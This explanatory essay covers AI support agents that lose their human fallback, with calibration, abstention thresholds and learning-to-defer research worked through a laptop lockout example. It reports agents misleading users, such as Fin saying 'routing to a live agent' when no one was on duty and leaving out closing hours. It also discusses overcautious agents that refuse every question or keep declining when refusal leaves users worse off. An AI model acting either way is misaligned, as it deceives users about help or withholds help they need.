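# What AI assistants must disclose about uncertainty when no human expert can be reached

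## What does it mean for an AI assistant to lose its human fallback?

A support agent is an AI system that answers questions or carries out tasks for customers or employees who need help. Companies have support agents take customer service and IT helpdesk requests first, usually with human staff as backup. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes a common division of work on corporate helpdesks, in which the agent resolves routine access and software problems and human technicians handle more complex tickets. A support agent's human fallback is a person who can take over a case the agent cannot handle.

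The White House's *human alternatives consideration and fallback*, part of its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called for automated systems to offer "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback system". One of its examples is a patient who went without pain relief because of a system's error. Even after she found an explanation for the problem, her doctors were afraid to override the system. She could reach her doctors, but they were not a fallback because they would not take over from the system.

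An employee's laptop restarts at eleven at night and asks for a 48-digit recovery key because BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, has locked the drive. She opens her company's support agent on her phone. The likeliest fix is to look up the key herself, which Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery process* says employees can do by default if their keys are stored with their work accounts. But her organisation may have blocked this, the key may never have been backed up, or, if the company reissued a colleague's laptop to her, she may need an administrator. The agent has no record of which applies. By day it would pass her to a technician, but none is on duty until eight in the morning. The agent could easily give a bad answer by suggesting a reset, which would get the laptop running again. Microsoft warns that a reset removes all files and that its support staff cannot recreate a lost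 key.

An AI agent might take a wrong action as well as suggest one. *Helping the helpdesk* (Ward, 2026) describes AI agents that work out the steps to a fix and then carry them out.

### The basic terms

Escalation means passing a case from the support agent to a person. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, lists complex, urgent and sensitive inquiries as reasons to escalate. When nobody is on duty, it matters what counts as escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into small programs of yes-or-no checks, includes a check on whether an agent's reply has escalated. A live transfer, a ticket that a human specialist will handle, or a statement that a person will be in touch counts, but a phone number, an email address or a general help link does not. So the agent has escalated the laptop case if it opens a ticket for the morning technician, but not if it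 only gives the employee the helpdesk's number. The check covers only the text of the reply, so a promise of contact passes whether or not anyone keeps it.

Abstention is declining to give an answer because it is too likely to be wrong or cannot be known. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024) uses the word more widely, for any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm, and treats abstention as a matter of degree. "I don't know whether your company lets staff see their own keys" is a full abstention. "I can't be certain, but try your account page" is a partial one. Abstention and escalation are separate acts, though during the day they usually happen together. At night the agent can still abstain, but with nobody to escalate to, the employee is no closer to an answer.

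An AI system often decides whether to abstain based on its confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. For example, it might be 70% confident that the key is on the account page. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about seventy of every hundred answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. The answer threshold is the lowest confidence at which the system answers instead of abstaining or escalating. With a threshold of 80%, it would withhold the account-page answer. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer, an abstention and an escalation would each be.

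Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, so an agent that answers sixty out of a hundred night-time requests has 60% coverage. A high threshold raises accuracy but lowers coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out the extreme case, in which a model avoids mistakes by refusing every question and so provides no answers.

### How the person goes missing

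Some services never had a human fallback. BoldDesk, a helpdesk software company, explains that a company can set up an AI-only chat by entering a schedule that marks it as closed at all hours. The agent then handles every conversation and offers a ticket form when it fails. This loss is permanent, but it is also the easiest kind for an agent to take into account, since the company can write it into the instructions on the first day. If someone reads the tickets, users have lost live help but can still get slow help. If nobody does, the form only appears to pass the problem to a person.

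When human support closes for the night, the closure is temporary, and software can look up when it will end. On Zendesk, an AI agent can check the operating hours, or whether anyone on a given team is available, and change its reply accordingly, but only if the company builds that check into the conversation. In *office hours when using Fin AI* (2025), a customer of the software company Intercom complained about its AI agent, Fin. When people asked for a human after hours, Fin replied "routing to a live agent" and the chat sat in an unassigned pile. An Intercom engineer confirmed that Fin could not tell people about the team's hours without a more advanced workflow tool, which this customer's plan lacked. Meinhardt (2026), in *Fin escalates outside office hours, breaks flow, and creates backlog*, described a telecom company with chat support by day, telephone support until 10 PM and nobody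 until 7 AM. The company had written guidance for Fin that referred to the time of day, but Fin applied it whether or not the company was open.

When the support desk is closed, what happens to a user's case depends on the set-up. Zendesk lists four options for the hours when staff are away: leave the AI agent to help on its own, hide the chat window, block escalation, or let customers create a ticket for follow-up. If the locked-out employee can create a ticket, her case waits until morning, but if escalation is blocked, no one follows up unless she raises it again.

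A full queue is also temporary, but no schedule shows when it will clear. Zendesk gives the example of a team of four that works nine to five and handles 200 to 250 conversations a day. Too many escalated chats would overload it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models the experts' queue as having a fixed capacity. Once the queue is full, the system cannot pass on another case, however doubtful its answer. An AI agent can learn that the queue is full only from a live check, which may come late. According to Microsoft's *Manage overflow of work items in queues*, the company's customer service product checks for a full or closed queue only after the AI agent has escalated. The agent therefore decides to hand over before the software has checked whether anyone can take the case. Unless the company using the product has chosen otherwise, the case joins the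 queue anyway and the customer waits.

A queue can also close or lose its staff while people are still waiting. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a feature for conversations that would otherwise go unserved when this happens. An agent's promise to connect someone with a person can therefore become false during the wait, even if it was true when the agent made it.

Staff cuts are harder to classify because a company may reverse them but sets no date for doing so. They are probably also the loss that an agent is least able to detect. If the one technician who understood the old payroll system leaves, the opening hours stay the same, the queue still accepts tickets, and an availability check still shows that somebody is there. The only change the agent can see may be longer waits.

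Finally, a company can switch escalation off even when its staff are available. The loss lasts until the company changes the setting, and the company can tell the agent about it. Zendesk's *Can I configure my AI agent to prevent conversation handoff to agents* advises telling customers as well. However, an agent that has been told escalation is off may not have been told why. When Meinhardt's company tried switching it off outside opening hours, Fin told customers that it could not connect them to a human from the chat. That reply would suit a permanent loss, but this one was temporary, and Fin left out that the team was closed and when it would reopen.

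### What escalation did unnoticed

A handover to a human is meant to get the user a better answer, but it also serves several other purposes. Few of these appear in a support agent's specification, so they can disappear without anyone deciding to drop them.

One job of the human fallback was to catch errors, and not only wrong answers. Microsoft's template for key recovery has the helpdesk verify that the person asking is the laptop's authorised user, and find out why the drive locked before giving out the key, since the cause may be tampering or malicious software. An agent that only finds the right key skips both checks. Even when staff are available, an agent that escalates only when its confidence is low will pass its confident mistakes straight to the user. Some services catch part of what escalation misses by having staff monitor chats, but that monitoring also stops when the staff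 go home. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) examines an Alibaba customer service operation where some chats reached a person because the inquiry had gone beyond the AI's capabilities, and in others human workers stepped in before the algorithm called for them.

A handover also told the user that the case was hard and that any answer the agent had already given deserved some suspicion. Under Microsoft's design guidance, an AI system falls back to another automated method or to a human at a set level of uncertainty, and designers should tell the user about a handover to a human in time to react. Without a handover, the user sees no sign of the agent's doubt, since an answer at 55% confidence can read the same as one at 99%. The guidance also includes the user among the people who may receive control. The employee at eleven at night is in that position, but she can't know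 she has become the fallback unless the agent makes that clear.

When an AI assistant loses its human fallback, the user's problem may also be left without an owner. IT departments have firm rules about who owns an incident. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Incident Escalation* keeps ownership with the service desk, whichever IT group is working on the fix. Emory University's *Incident Roles and Responsibilities* gives ownership to the first-line analyst, who updates the user at agreed intervals and confirms with them that the problem is solved. Emory's rule is written for a human analyst. If an AI support agent fills that role, a person may first take on the case only when it is escalated. Without escalation, perhaps nobody does, and nobody notices on Wednesday that an employee who lost access on Monday still cannot work.

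The human fallback's least visible job was producing corrections. When a person handles a case, the outcome can show whether the AI's answer would have been right. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, made collecting corrections part of the daily work of Airbnb's support staff. The staff compare two replies the AI system suggests, record whether they used one and why, rate the documents the system drew on, and flag missing knowledge. The company then retrains the system on those records.

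In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the system learns whether an answer was correct only if an expert reviewed it. Even when experts are available, a system that becomes too optimistic about one kind of question stops sending those questions for review, and so loses the evidence that would have corrected it. With no reviewer at all, it loses that evidence for every kind of question. Checking calibration requires someone to find out how often answers were right. If a help desk closes overnight, its staff can review the log in the morning. A service without staff has to rely on weaker evidence, such as complaints and repeat visits, which can miss serious errors because an employee who wiped her laptop on the agent's advice may not come back to report it.

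### What the user may need to know

When a technician was available, an agent could convey several facts at once by saying "I'm transferring you." An agent that can't truthfully say that has to state each fact separately.

The employee can use the probability that the answer is right to decide whether to try it. A 70% chance is enough to justify looking at the account page, which would waste only a minute if the answer were wrong, but it is a poor reason to reset the laptop and lose her files.

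Knowing why the agent is unsure is often more useful to the user than the number, because she may be able to settle the doubt herself. She may know whether the laptop had an earlier owner, and she can open the page to find out whether the company blocks staff from viewing their keys. She won't be able to settle everything. If she finds no key, an administrator may still be able to retrieve one, and it helps her to know this before she concludes that the key is gone.

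Whether a person will follow up depends on the organisation, not on the quality of the answer. An assistant can be 99% sure of its answer when nobody is on duty. The employee mainly needs to know about follow-up in case the answer fails. If someone will pick up her ticket in the morning, she can leave the laptop alone until then; otherwise, she should look for help elsewhere. Saying nothing about follow-up can also mislead her. On Intercom's forum, a customer posting as Tinsel the Elf (2025) reported in *How to train Fin to give a message* that people who asked for a human when none was available still expected one soon.

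For the laptop, a short reply can cover all of this: "Your key is probably on your work account page. If you can't see it there, the company may have restricted access, and a technician may still be able to get it. Nobody is on duty until eight, when a technician will read the ticket I've opened. Please don't reset the laptop before then, because that deletes your files."

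## How does the choice between answering and abstaining change when nobody can take over?

The designers of a support agent have to decide how confident it must be before it tells the locked-out employee to look on her account page. The classic method is Chow's rule, an optimal way for pattern recognition systems to reject doubtful cases, which Chow described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule sets one penalty for a mistake and another for a rejection, where the system declines to decide. The system multiplies the penalty for a mistake by the chance that its best answer is wrong, and it rejects the case if the result is higher than the penalty for a rejection. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, so the system answers only when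 it is more than 80% confident. Confidence levels of 88% and 96% therefore lead to the same decision.

Engineers often can't assign those numbers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask readers to imagine putting a number on how bad it is for an autopilot to disengage. They used selective prediction instead, which lets a system answer only some questions to lower its error rate on those it answers. The engineer picks a tolerable error rate, and the system answers as many questions as it can without exceeding it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this exchange of fewer answers for greater accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off.

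Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the trade-off between answering more often and making fewer errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They started with an image classifier that got about 6.5% of the photographs wrong, ranked its answers by confidence, and used about 5,000 labelled photographs to find a confidence threshold for each target error rate. They then tested the thresholds on about 5,000 new photographs. With a target of 5%, the classifier answered 96% of them and got 4.9% of its answers wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% and got 0.9% wrong. The method only requires confidence to rank the answers correctly, so answers given with 90% confidence don't have to be right 90% of the time.

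Neither figure covers what happens to the 21% of photographs that the classifier declined to classify. The paper's motivating example is a self-driving car that alerts a human driver, who is "hopefully not sleeping at that time", to take over. The car's coverage and error rate would be the same if the driver were asleep.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that setting a penalty for abstaining, a target error rate or a target coverage leads to the same kind of policy, in which the system answers when the expected loss from answering is below some threshold. The penalty is easier to keep up to date than the error target. If a company set the penalty to what a handover to a technician costs, it can see that the figure is wrong once the technicians have left. But if it told its agent to keep errors under 1%, that target still looks reasonable,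 and the agent goes on declining the same questions even though each refusal now leaves the user worse off than before.

### Deferring to a particular expert

A fixed penalty for rejection also assumes that every handover is equally good. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) dropped that assumption and introduced learning to defer, in which engineers train a system to decide which cases to answer and which to send to an expert. They score the system and the expert together, so the expert's mistakes count against the decision to defer. In the paper's example, a model that screens for melanoma is inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind, and under a fixed penalty it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should probably make the call itself. The paper proved that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case of learning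 to defer in which deferring adds the same loss every time, as it would with an expert who was never wrong. When a model declines a case, someone usually still has to decide it, as the paper also pointed out, and at eleven at night that person is the employee.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's. If their mistakes are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. The expert may have information that the model lacks. For instance, a technician might be able to look up whether the company reissued the laptop. Since consultation usually does carry a penalty, *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) suggests adding a fixed penalty for it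 to the penalty for the expert's mistakes. Where there are several experts, the best policy picks the one with the lowest expected total penalty in each case, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) sets out. When no expert is available, the same comparison still works with fewer options.

A model trained alongside an expert can be poorly prepared to work alone. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases that a simple model cannot learn to handle at once. In the best joint system, the model specialises in one group and leaves the other to the expert, who handles it perfectly. If the expert leaves, the model faces the questions it learned to leave to the expert, and adjusting its threshold for answering will not improve those answers. A support agent built on a general-purpose language model should be less exposed to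 this problem, provided nobody tuned it around a particular team.

### The threshold with and without a technician

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, applied this reasoning to language models that either act on their own prediction or escalate to a person. Call the agent's confidence p, and assume for now that it is calibrated. A correct answer costs nothing and a wrong one costs c_wrong, so answering costs (1 − p) × c_wrong on average. Escalation costs c_escalate, whatever the agent would have answered. The agent should therefore answer when

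(1 − p) × c_wrong < c_escalate

Dividing by c_wrong and rearranging gives

p > 1 − c_escalate / c_wrong

Suppose that during the day an employee loses 60 minutes to a wrong fix and 15 minutes to a handover to a technician. The confidence threshold for answering instead of handing over is then 1 − 15/60, or 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that any other threshold has a higher expected loss.

That figure is for a technician who is always right. If the technician is right 95% of the time, escalation takes 15 minutes and adds a 5% chance of losing 60 more. The expected loss is then 18 minutes, and the threshold drops to 70%.

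At night the employee can't have a handover. If the agent doesn't answer, her problem stays unresolved, at a cost of c_unresolved. She would sleep through most of the nine hours until the helpdesk opens, so say that waiting costs her 45 minutes. The agent should now answer when

p > 1 − c_unresolved / c_wrong

This second formula slightly extends the published result, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved for an agent that can escalate to a person. It is again Chow's rule, with the penalty for abstaining set to the user's loss from an unsolved problem. The threshold becomes 1 − 45/60, or 25%.

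The answer changes again if the fix is a reset that erases the employee's files when it is the wrong fix. We count that loss as 600 minutes.

| Situation | Cost of a wrong answer (minutes) | Cost of the best alternative (minutes) | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, technician always right | 60 | 15 (escalate) | 75% |
| Day, technician right 95% of the time | 60 | 18 (escalate) | 70% |
| Night | 60 | 45 (wait) | 25% |
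| Day, wrong fix erases files | 600 | 15 (escalate) | 97.5% |
| Night, wrong fix erases files | 600 | 45 (wait) | 92.5% |

By day, a wrong fix delays the employee 45 minutes longer than a handover would. At night, it delays her only 15 minutes longer than waiting would, so the agent should offer some fixes that will probably fail, which it would never do with a technician on duty. The technician's absence hardly changes the threshold for the reset, which falls by five points instead of fifty and, at 92.5%, is still higher than the daytime threshold for an ordinary fix. A company that lowered its threshold equally for everything at closing time would set the right threshold for the account page but one far too low for the reset.

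The threshold need not fall at all, because it depends on the ratio of the time lost by not answering to the time lost to a wrong answer. The calculation so far has assumed that an ordinary wrong fix takes up 60 minutes at any hour. But the technician who could have taken the case could also have repaired the damage from a bad answer. Without the technician, the time lost by not answering tripled from 15 minutes to 45. If the time lost to a wrong answer also tripled, to 180 minutes, the threshold would stay at 75%. Having no human fallback is a reason to answer more freely only if it increases the time lost by not answering by a larger factor than the time lost to a wrong answer.

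Whether anyone follows up also matters. Suppose that nobody will ever read the employee's ticket, and that finding help elsewhere would take her 300 minutes. If a suggested fix fails, she still has to find that help, so a wrong answer means losing 300 minutes plus the time wasted on the attempt. If the attempt wastes 15 minutes, the threshold for answering is 1 − 300/315, or about 5%, so almost any harmless suggestion is worth making when other help is this hard to get. When a technician is on duty but has a long queue, the threshold falls somewhere between those of the day and night cases.

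The agent may also have a better option than either answering or abstaining. In the model that Montreuil and colleagues use, a system can gather extra information before it commits itself, and should do so when the information is expected to save more than it takes to obtain. For example, the agent could ask the employee whether the laptop had an earlier owner. Say the agent is 60% confident, and a two-minute question would settle whether the fix will work. There is a 40% chance that she would still have to wait 45 minutes after answering, so she would lose 20 minutes on average. She would lose an average of 24 minutes by trying the fix without that information, and 45 by waiting from the start.

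### Why users with different stakes need the number

Two employees ask for the same fix on the same night. The agent is 60% confident the fix will work and can't settle its doubt by asking a question. If the fix fails, the first employee will lose 60 minutes. That makes an average loss of 24 minutes if she tries it, compared with 45 if she waits, so she should try it. The second employee would lose 200 minutes to a failed fix because she would have to reinstall specialist software. She should wait, since she would lose 80 minutes on average by trying the fix and only 45 by waiting.

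No single threshold works for both people. If the threshold is 60% or lower, the agent gives both the fix, and the second person loses an average of 35 minutes by following it. If the threshold is higher, the agent withholds the fix from both, and the first person loses an average of 21 minutes. An agent that knew what each stood to lose could use a threshold of 25% for the first and 77.5% for the second, but it usually won't know. It can tell them that the fix has a 60% chance of working and let each decide.

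This disclosure would have been worth very little during the day, when the technician was available. Escalation takes 15 minutes, which is less than either woman's expected loss from trying the fix, so the agent would have sent both to the technician without needing to know anything about their software.

Weather forecasters approach the same problem with a cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss from being caught without them. A user gets the most from a forecast by taking precautions whenever the probability of bad weather is higher than that ratio, according to *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For the two employees, the precaution is waiting and the bad weather is a failed fix. The first has a ratio of 45/60, or 75%, and the second has 45/200, or 22.5%. If the chance of failure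 is 40%, the first does better to try the fix and the second does better to wait.

In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that calibrated probabilities are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts to users at every cost-loss ratio. In a comparison in ECMWF's *Decisions decisions*, forecasts based on many model runs were likewise worth more than the centre's single high-resolution forecast at every ratio. Daniel Wilks of Cornell University considers probabilities essential for keeping the forecaster's job separate from the decision-maker's. A support agent that only answers or abstains does both jobs, and it makes the decision without knowing the user's stakes.

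Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues proved a more general version in *U-Calibration* (2023), for a forecaster who knows nothing about the people using the forecasts. If the forecaster aims for a good result on one scoring formula, such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, some users can still do badly. With calibrated forecasts, no user does appreciably worse per decision, over many decisions, than by relying on the average rate at which the event happens. Forecasts can offer this guarantee without being perfectly calibrated. But it applies only over many decisions, so it may not protect the employee in a single lockout.

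All of this depends on the 60% being accurate. Suppose that fixes to which the agent gives a 60% chance of working succeed only 20% of the time. The first employee tries hers and loses 48 minutes on average, three more than the 45 she would have lost by waiting. The second employee waits, as she would have done had she known the true rate, so the error makes no difference to her.

The agent's overconfidence hurts only people who would lose between about 56 and about 112 minutes to a wrong fix, and it hurts them more the closer they are to 112. People who would lose less should try the fix even at a 20% chance of success, and people who would lose more will wait even at 60%. For someone who would lose 110 minutes, the stated 60% makes trying the fix look slightly better than waiting, with an average loss of 44 minutes against 45. At the real 20%, the average loss from trying it is 88 minutes.

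Murphy found the same unevenness in weather forecasts. Unreliable probabilities could be less useful than a yes-or-no forecast or the long-run average, but only for some cost-loss ratios. He also found that moderately unreliable probabilities kept their advantage for most users, which is encouraging for a support agent that is off by a few points, but not for one that is off by forty. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) sets the standard that a user should have no reason to prefer a simple average to the published forecast, and this agent doesn't meet it. The employees would be better served by a sentence such as "this fix has worked for about one person in five", if the company has the records to support it.

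### Testing the assumptions

The calculation needs every loss in a single unit, and Franc and colleagues warn that this is difficult when losses from mistakes and rejections come in different units. Minutes are a fair measure of a wasted evening but not of lost files. The 600 minutes used here would be far too low if the laptop held the only copy of something irreplaceable.

The time lost by waiting is also much harder for a company to estimate than the time lost in a handover. Logs show how long handovers take, but not what the employee has planned for the morning. If she has a presentation at nine, she might lose 55 minutes by waiting, and the threshold for an ordinary fix would be 8%. If she has nothing to do until lunch, she might lose 15 minutes, and the threshold would be 75%, the same as during the day. This strengthens the case for telling her the probability, since she knows her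 schedule.

Calibration is the assumption most likely to fail. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that expected cost rises as an agent's confidence departs from its accuracy in either direction. If the agent overstates its chances by ten points, a threshold of 75% works like one of 65%. The models they tested overstated their chances in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, and the models' own thresholds for escalating varied widely. When a technician is on duty, the agent escalates any case it rates below 75%, so misjudging a 40% chance does no harm unless the estimate reaches that threshold. At night, the agent passes an ordinary fix to the user at anything above 25%, so its confidence has to be accurate over a much wider range.

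A company with nobody left to review the agent's answers also can't check its accuracy by looking only at how often it abstains. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* shows how to calculate an optimal system's error rate from its rejections alone, but the calculation assumes that the system's probabilities are correct. If the agent were overconfident, the estimated error rate would be too low.

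The argument for disclosure also depends on users knowing their own stakes. Kleinberg and colleagues model users who know what each outcome is worth to them and choose on that basis. The locked-out employee may not know that a reset deletes her files. If she thinks a failed reset would set her back 60 minutes when it would really set her back 600, a perfectly calibrated 60% chance of success will lead her to try it. She would then lose 240 minutes on average, compared with 45 if she waited. The difference of 195 minutes is far more than the first employee lost because of a probability that was off by forty points. A support agent that gives the odds of a risky fix therefore has to say what happens if the fix fails. If it can't be sure the user has understood, abstaining below a high confidence threshold is safer than giving the odds.

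Finally, the losses may not all fall on the user. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have the same person bear the losses from both escalations and errors. On a helpdesk, the company pays the technician and the employee loses the files. Suppose the company bears the 15 minutes of a handover but only 20 of the 60 minutes that a wrong fix wastes. If it considered only its own losses, it would let the agent answer by day with a 25% chance of being right, while the employee would want 75%. At night, the company may instead prefer an agent that never answers, because it might lose nothing when a question goes unanswered.

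Disclosing uncertainty to the user doesn't protect people outside the conversation. An employee might reasonably try a fix with a 60% chance of working on her own laptop, then accept the same odds with a payroll file that two hundred colleagues depend on. When other people could be harmed, the agent itself has to include their losses in c_wrong. The formula also assigns no loss to a correct answer, even when the wrong person receives it, so it can't replace the helpdesk's check on who is asking for a recovery key.

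## What if experts are overloaded, sometimes absent, or replaced by another model?

A technician with twenty tickets waiting can still take a case, but not in the 15 minutes that the daytime calculation assumed. Saketos and colleagues worked out how an AI system should make decisions when its experts are on duty but busy.

Their model runs in rounds. In each round a question may arrive, and a language model produces an answer and a confidence level. One way to get that level is to have the language model answer the question twenty times, keep the most common answer, and count how many of the twenty match it. Based on the confidence level and the number of cases waiting for an expert, the system either gives the user the language model's answer or adds the case to the queue. The experts are always right, but they may take many rounds to reach a case.

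A wrong answer costs c_e, an expert's review costs c_exp, and every waiting case costs c_hold per round. Call h the share of answers at a given confidence level that are right. Answering then costs (1 − h) × c_e on average. Escalating costs M(b), where b is the number of cases already waiting. M(b) is the review cost plus all the extra waiting that one more case is expected to cause. The system escalates when

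(1 − h) × c_e > M(b)

or, put as a threshold, when h is below 1 − M(b)/c_e. This is the earlier threshold for escalating, except that the cost of a handover now rises with the queue.

The last round is the easiest to work through because a review can't delay any later cases. Suppose a wrong answer adds 60 to the loss, a review adds 5, and each waiting case adds 1 per round. Suppose also that the experts have a 50% chance of finishing one case in any round. If the queue is empty, they have a 50% chance of finishing the new case at once. Otherwise it waits two more rounds on average, so waiting adds an expected 1 to the loss and M(0) = 5 + 1 = 6. Each case ahead of it adds two rounds on average, so M(b) = 6 + 2b.

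| Cases waiting | Cost of escalating | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 90% |
| 5 | 16 | 73% |
| 10 | 26 | 57% |
| 20 | 46 | 23% |
| 27 | 60 | 0% |
| Queue full | Escalation impossible | None: the system always answers |

In earlier rounds, an escalated case can also delay future cases. Saketos and colleagues proved that the threshold is never higher than in the last round with an empty queue, so with these costs it never exceeds 90%.

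The bottom two rows would be alarming on a real helpdesk. With 27 cases waiting, the system gives the user an answer even when it estimates no chance of being right, because the model has no option to abstain. Adding the previous section's cost of leaving a problem unsolved would fix this. If that cost is 45, the system should abstain whenever escalating costs more than 45, and the threshold never falls below 25%, however long the queue gets. For a reset that could erase files, where a wrong answer costs 600, the minimum is 92.5%.

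### Learning only from the cases an expert reviews

The calculation needs h, which is unknown at first and can be estimated only from the cases that experts review, a limitation called selective feedback. KL-PBD, the method that Saketos and colleagues propose, handles this by keeping a pessimistic estimate of h for each confidence level. The estimate starts at zero and rises as experts confirm more answers. The system decides as if this low estimate were true, so it escalates more of the cases it has the least information about.

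They measured regret, the extra cost compared with the best policy for someone who knew every h from the start. With K confidence levels and T rounds, KL-PBD's regret grows in proportion to K log T if each level's accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds, and roughly to √(KT) in the worst case. In both cases, the regret per question shrinks towards zero as T grows. They also proved that no method can do much better in general.

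Their tests used small Qwen language models and 100,000 questions drawn from each of three collections: GSM8K (school maths problems), NuminaMath (harder maths) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). A wrong answer cost 1, so a regret of 100 is as bad as 100 extra wrong answers. These are the results for the larger of the two main models, Qwen3-4B:

| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
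| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Same rule, using the plain average instead of a low estimate | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Same rule, taking the model's confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| A learning method that ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Taking the model's confidence at face value worked better than KL-PBD on NuminaMath, where agreement among the twenty answers predicted accuracy fairly well. Agreement was a poor predictor on MedMCQA, where unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time, and a system that treats unanimity as certainty never sends those cases for review. Ignoring the queue did little harm on GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time and seldom needed an expert.

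The plain average failed because a few lucky early reviews at some confidence level stopped the system from escalating similar cases. With an even smaller model on NuminaMath, the share of cases escalated ranged from 15% to 31% between runs, and regret from 11 to 10,658. The runs that escalated less tended to have more regret.

KL-PBD makes up for missing evidence by asking an expert. When the experts leave, it has no other way to get that evidence, so its estimates stay as they were after the last review. If a Windows update then changes which fixes work, the agent will go on reporting 80% confidence, and nobody will have the records to show that this is wrong.

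Regret wouldn't reveal the problem either. In one test, Saketos and colleagues set the penalty for expert review so high that the system never used it. The system got 68% of its answers right, collected no feedback and had zero regret, because the best policy would never have called an expert either.

A company that expects to lose its technicians could have them review a sample of cases at every confidence level before they go, including cases the agent would normally answer alone. Not every method of saving experts' time would help here. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) trained systems to choose between experts with under 40% of the usual number of expert queries and no loss of accuracy. However, their training data already included the right answers, which a helpdesk without technicians lacks.

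### Experts who tire or come and go

Real experts also make mistakes, and their error rate can vary with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% by late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a system that uses the expert's recent record to help decide whether to defer. They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with three simulated experts, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three people who had labelled the same photographs. Ordinary learning to defer got 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of the photographs right with the three experts. The new system got 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%, largely by classifying more photographs itself when the expert was doing badly. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed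 the three people's actual answers, though the smallest could not be distinguished from chance. The system also beat ordinary learning to defer on simulated chest X-ray and hate speech tasks.

The system did nearly as well with no feedback on the expert's answers, losing at most 0.36 percentage points, because it had learned in training when each expert tended to make mistakes. So if a technician reliably gets worse towards the end of a shift, a support agent could allow for that using only the clock. Feedback mattered more when the expert didn't follow their usual pattern. But a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert gets no feedback on that person and can't tell when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

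An agent may tire the expert by sending them cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulated experts who improve as they warm up and then decline with each case they receive. Its system, which counts those cases, was more accurate than existing methods on four image collections when every method sent the expert the same share of cases. On a helpdesk, M(b) would also have to include this fatigue, because each escalated case makes the technician a little less reliable on the next one.

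Experts can also be absent. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) models a system that receives a list of available experts in each round and either picks one or answers itself. It occasionally chooses at random so that it keeps learning about options it would otherwise ignore. One test used 100,000 Reuters news stories in four categories and three simulated experts, each of whom knew two categories and guessed at the rest. During the run, the experts' availability and the categories they knew both changed. The system still sent stories mostly to experts who could classify them, and its accuracy rose. Under some technical assumptions, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the regret per round again shrinks towards zero.

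Dang and colleagues can promise this as experts come and go partly because their system gets feedback on whether its own answers were right. A support agent can sometimes get this feedback too. The locked-out employee will know within a minute whether her key is on the account page, and the agent can ask her. But neither of them will know whether the agent has misread the company's policy on lost laptops. Without technicians, a company can still check calibration on fixes that visibly work or fail, but it shouldn't assume the result holds for other kinds of answers.

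### Callbacks, defaults and stronger models

If no expert is available, the simplest alternative is to have the same expert respond later. Suppose that twenty employees leave tickets overnight, and the only technician starts at eight and spends 15 minutes on each. The technician doesn't reach the last ticket until 12:45, so an agent that told all twenty employees "a technician will read your ticket at eight" misled nearly all of them. Callbacks still provide corrections, as long as the agent records what it would have answered.

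Another substitute is an automated default, such as a fixed set of safe instructions that the agent gives whenever its confidence is low. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) examines when this kind of rule works. Raising the confidence threshold reliably improves the remaining answers only if no band of lower scores is right more often than the scores above it. In Doku's tests, this condition mostly held when the system was unsure because it had little data, such as on a new customer, but failed when the world had changed. On film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings violated the condition three times, as often as withholding answers at random. Scores that used recent data or disagreement between several models violated it once or twice.

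A support agent might likewise base its confidence on how many similar tickets it has seen. In the week after the company stops letting staff view their own keys, the agent's confidence in the old answer would still be high, so it would never use the default. Doku's condition also covers only cases where the system trusts its own prediction, so the company has to test separately whether the default helps the people who receive it.

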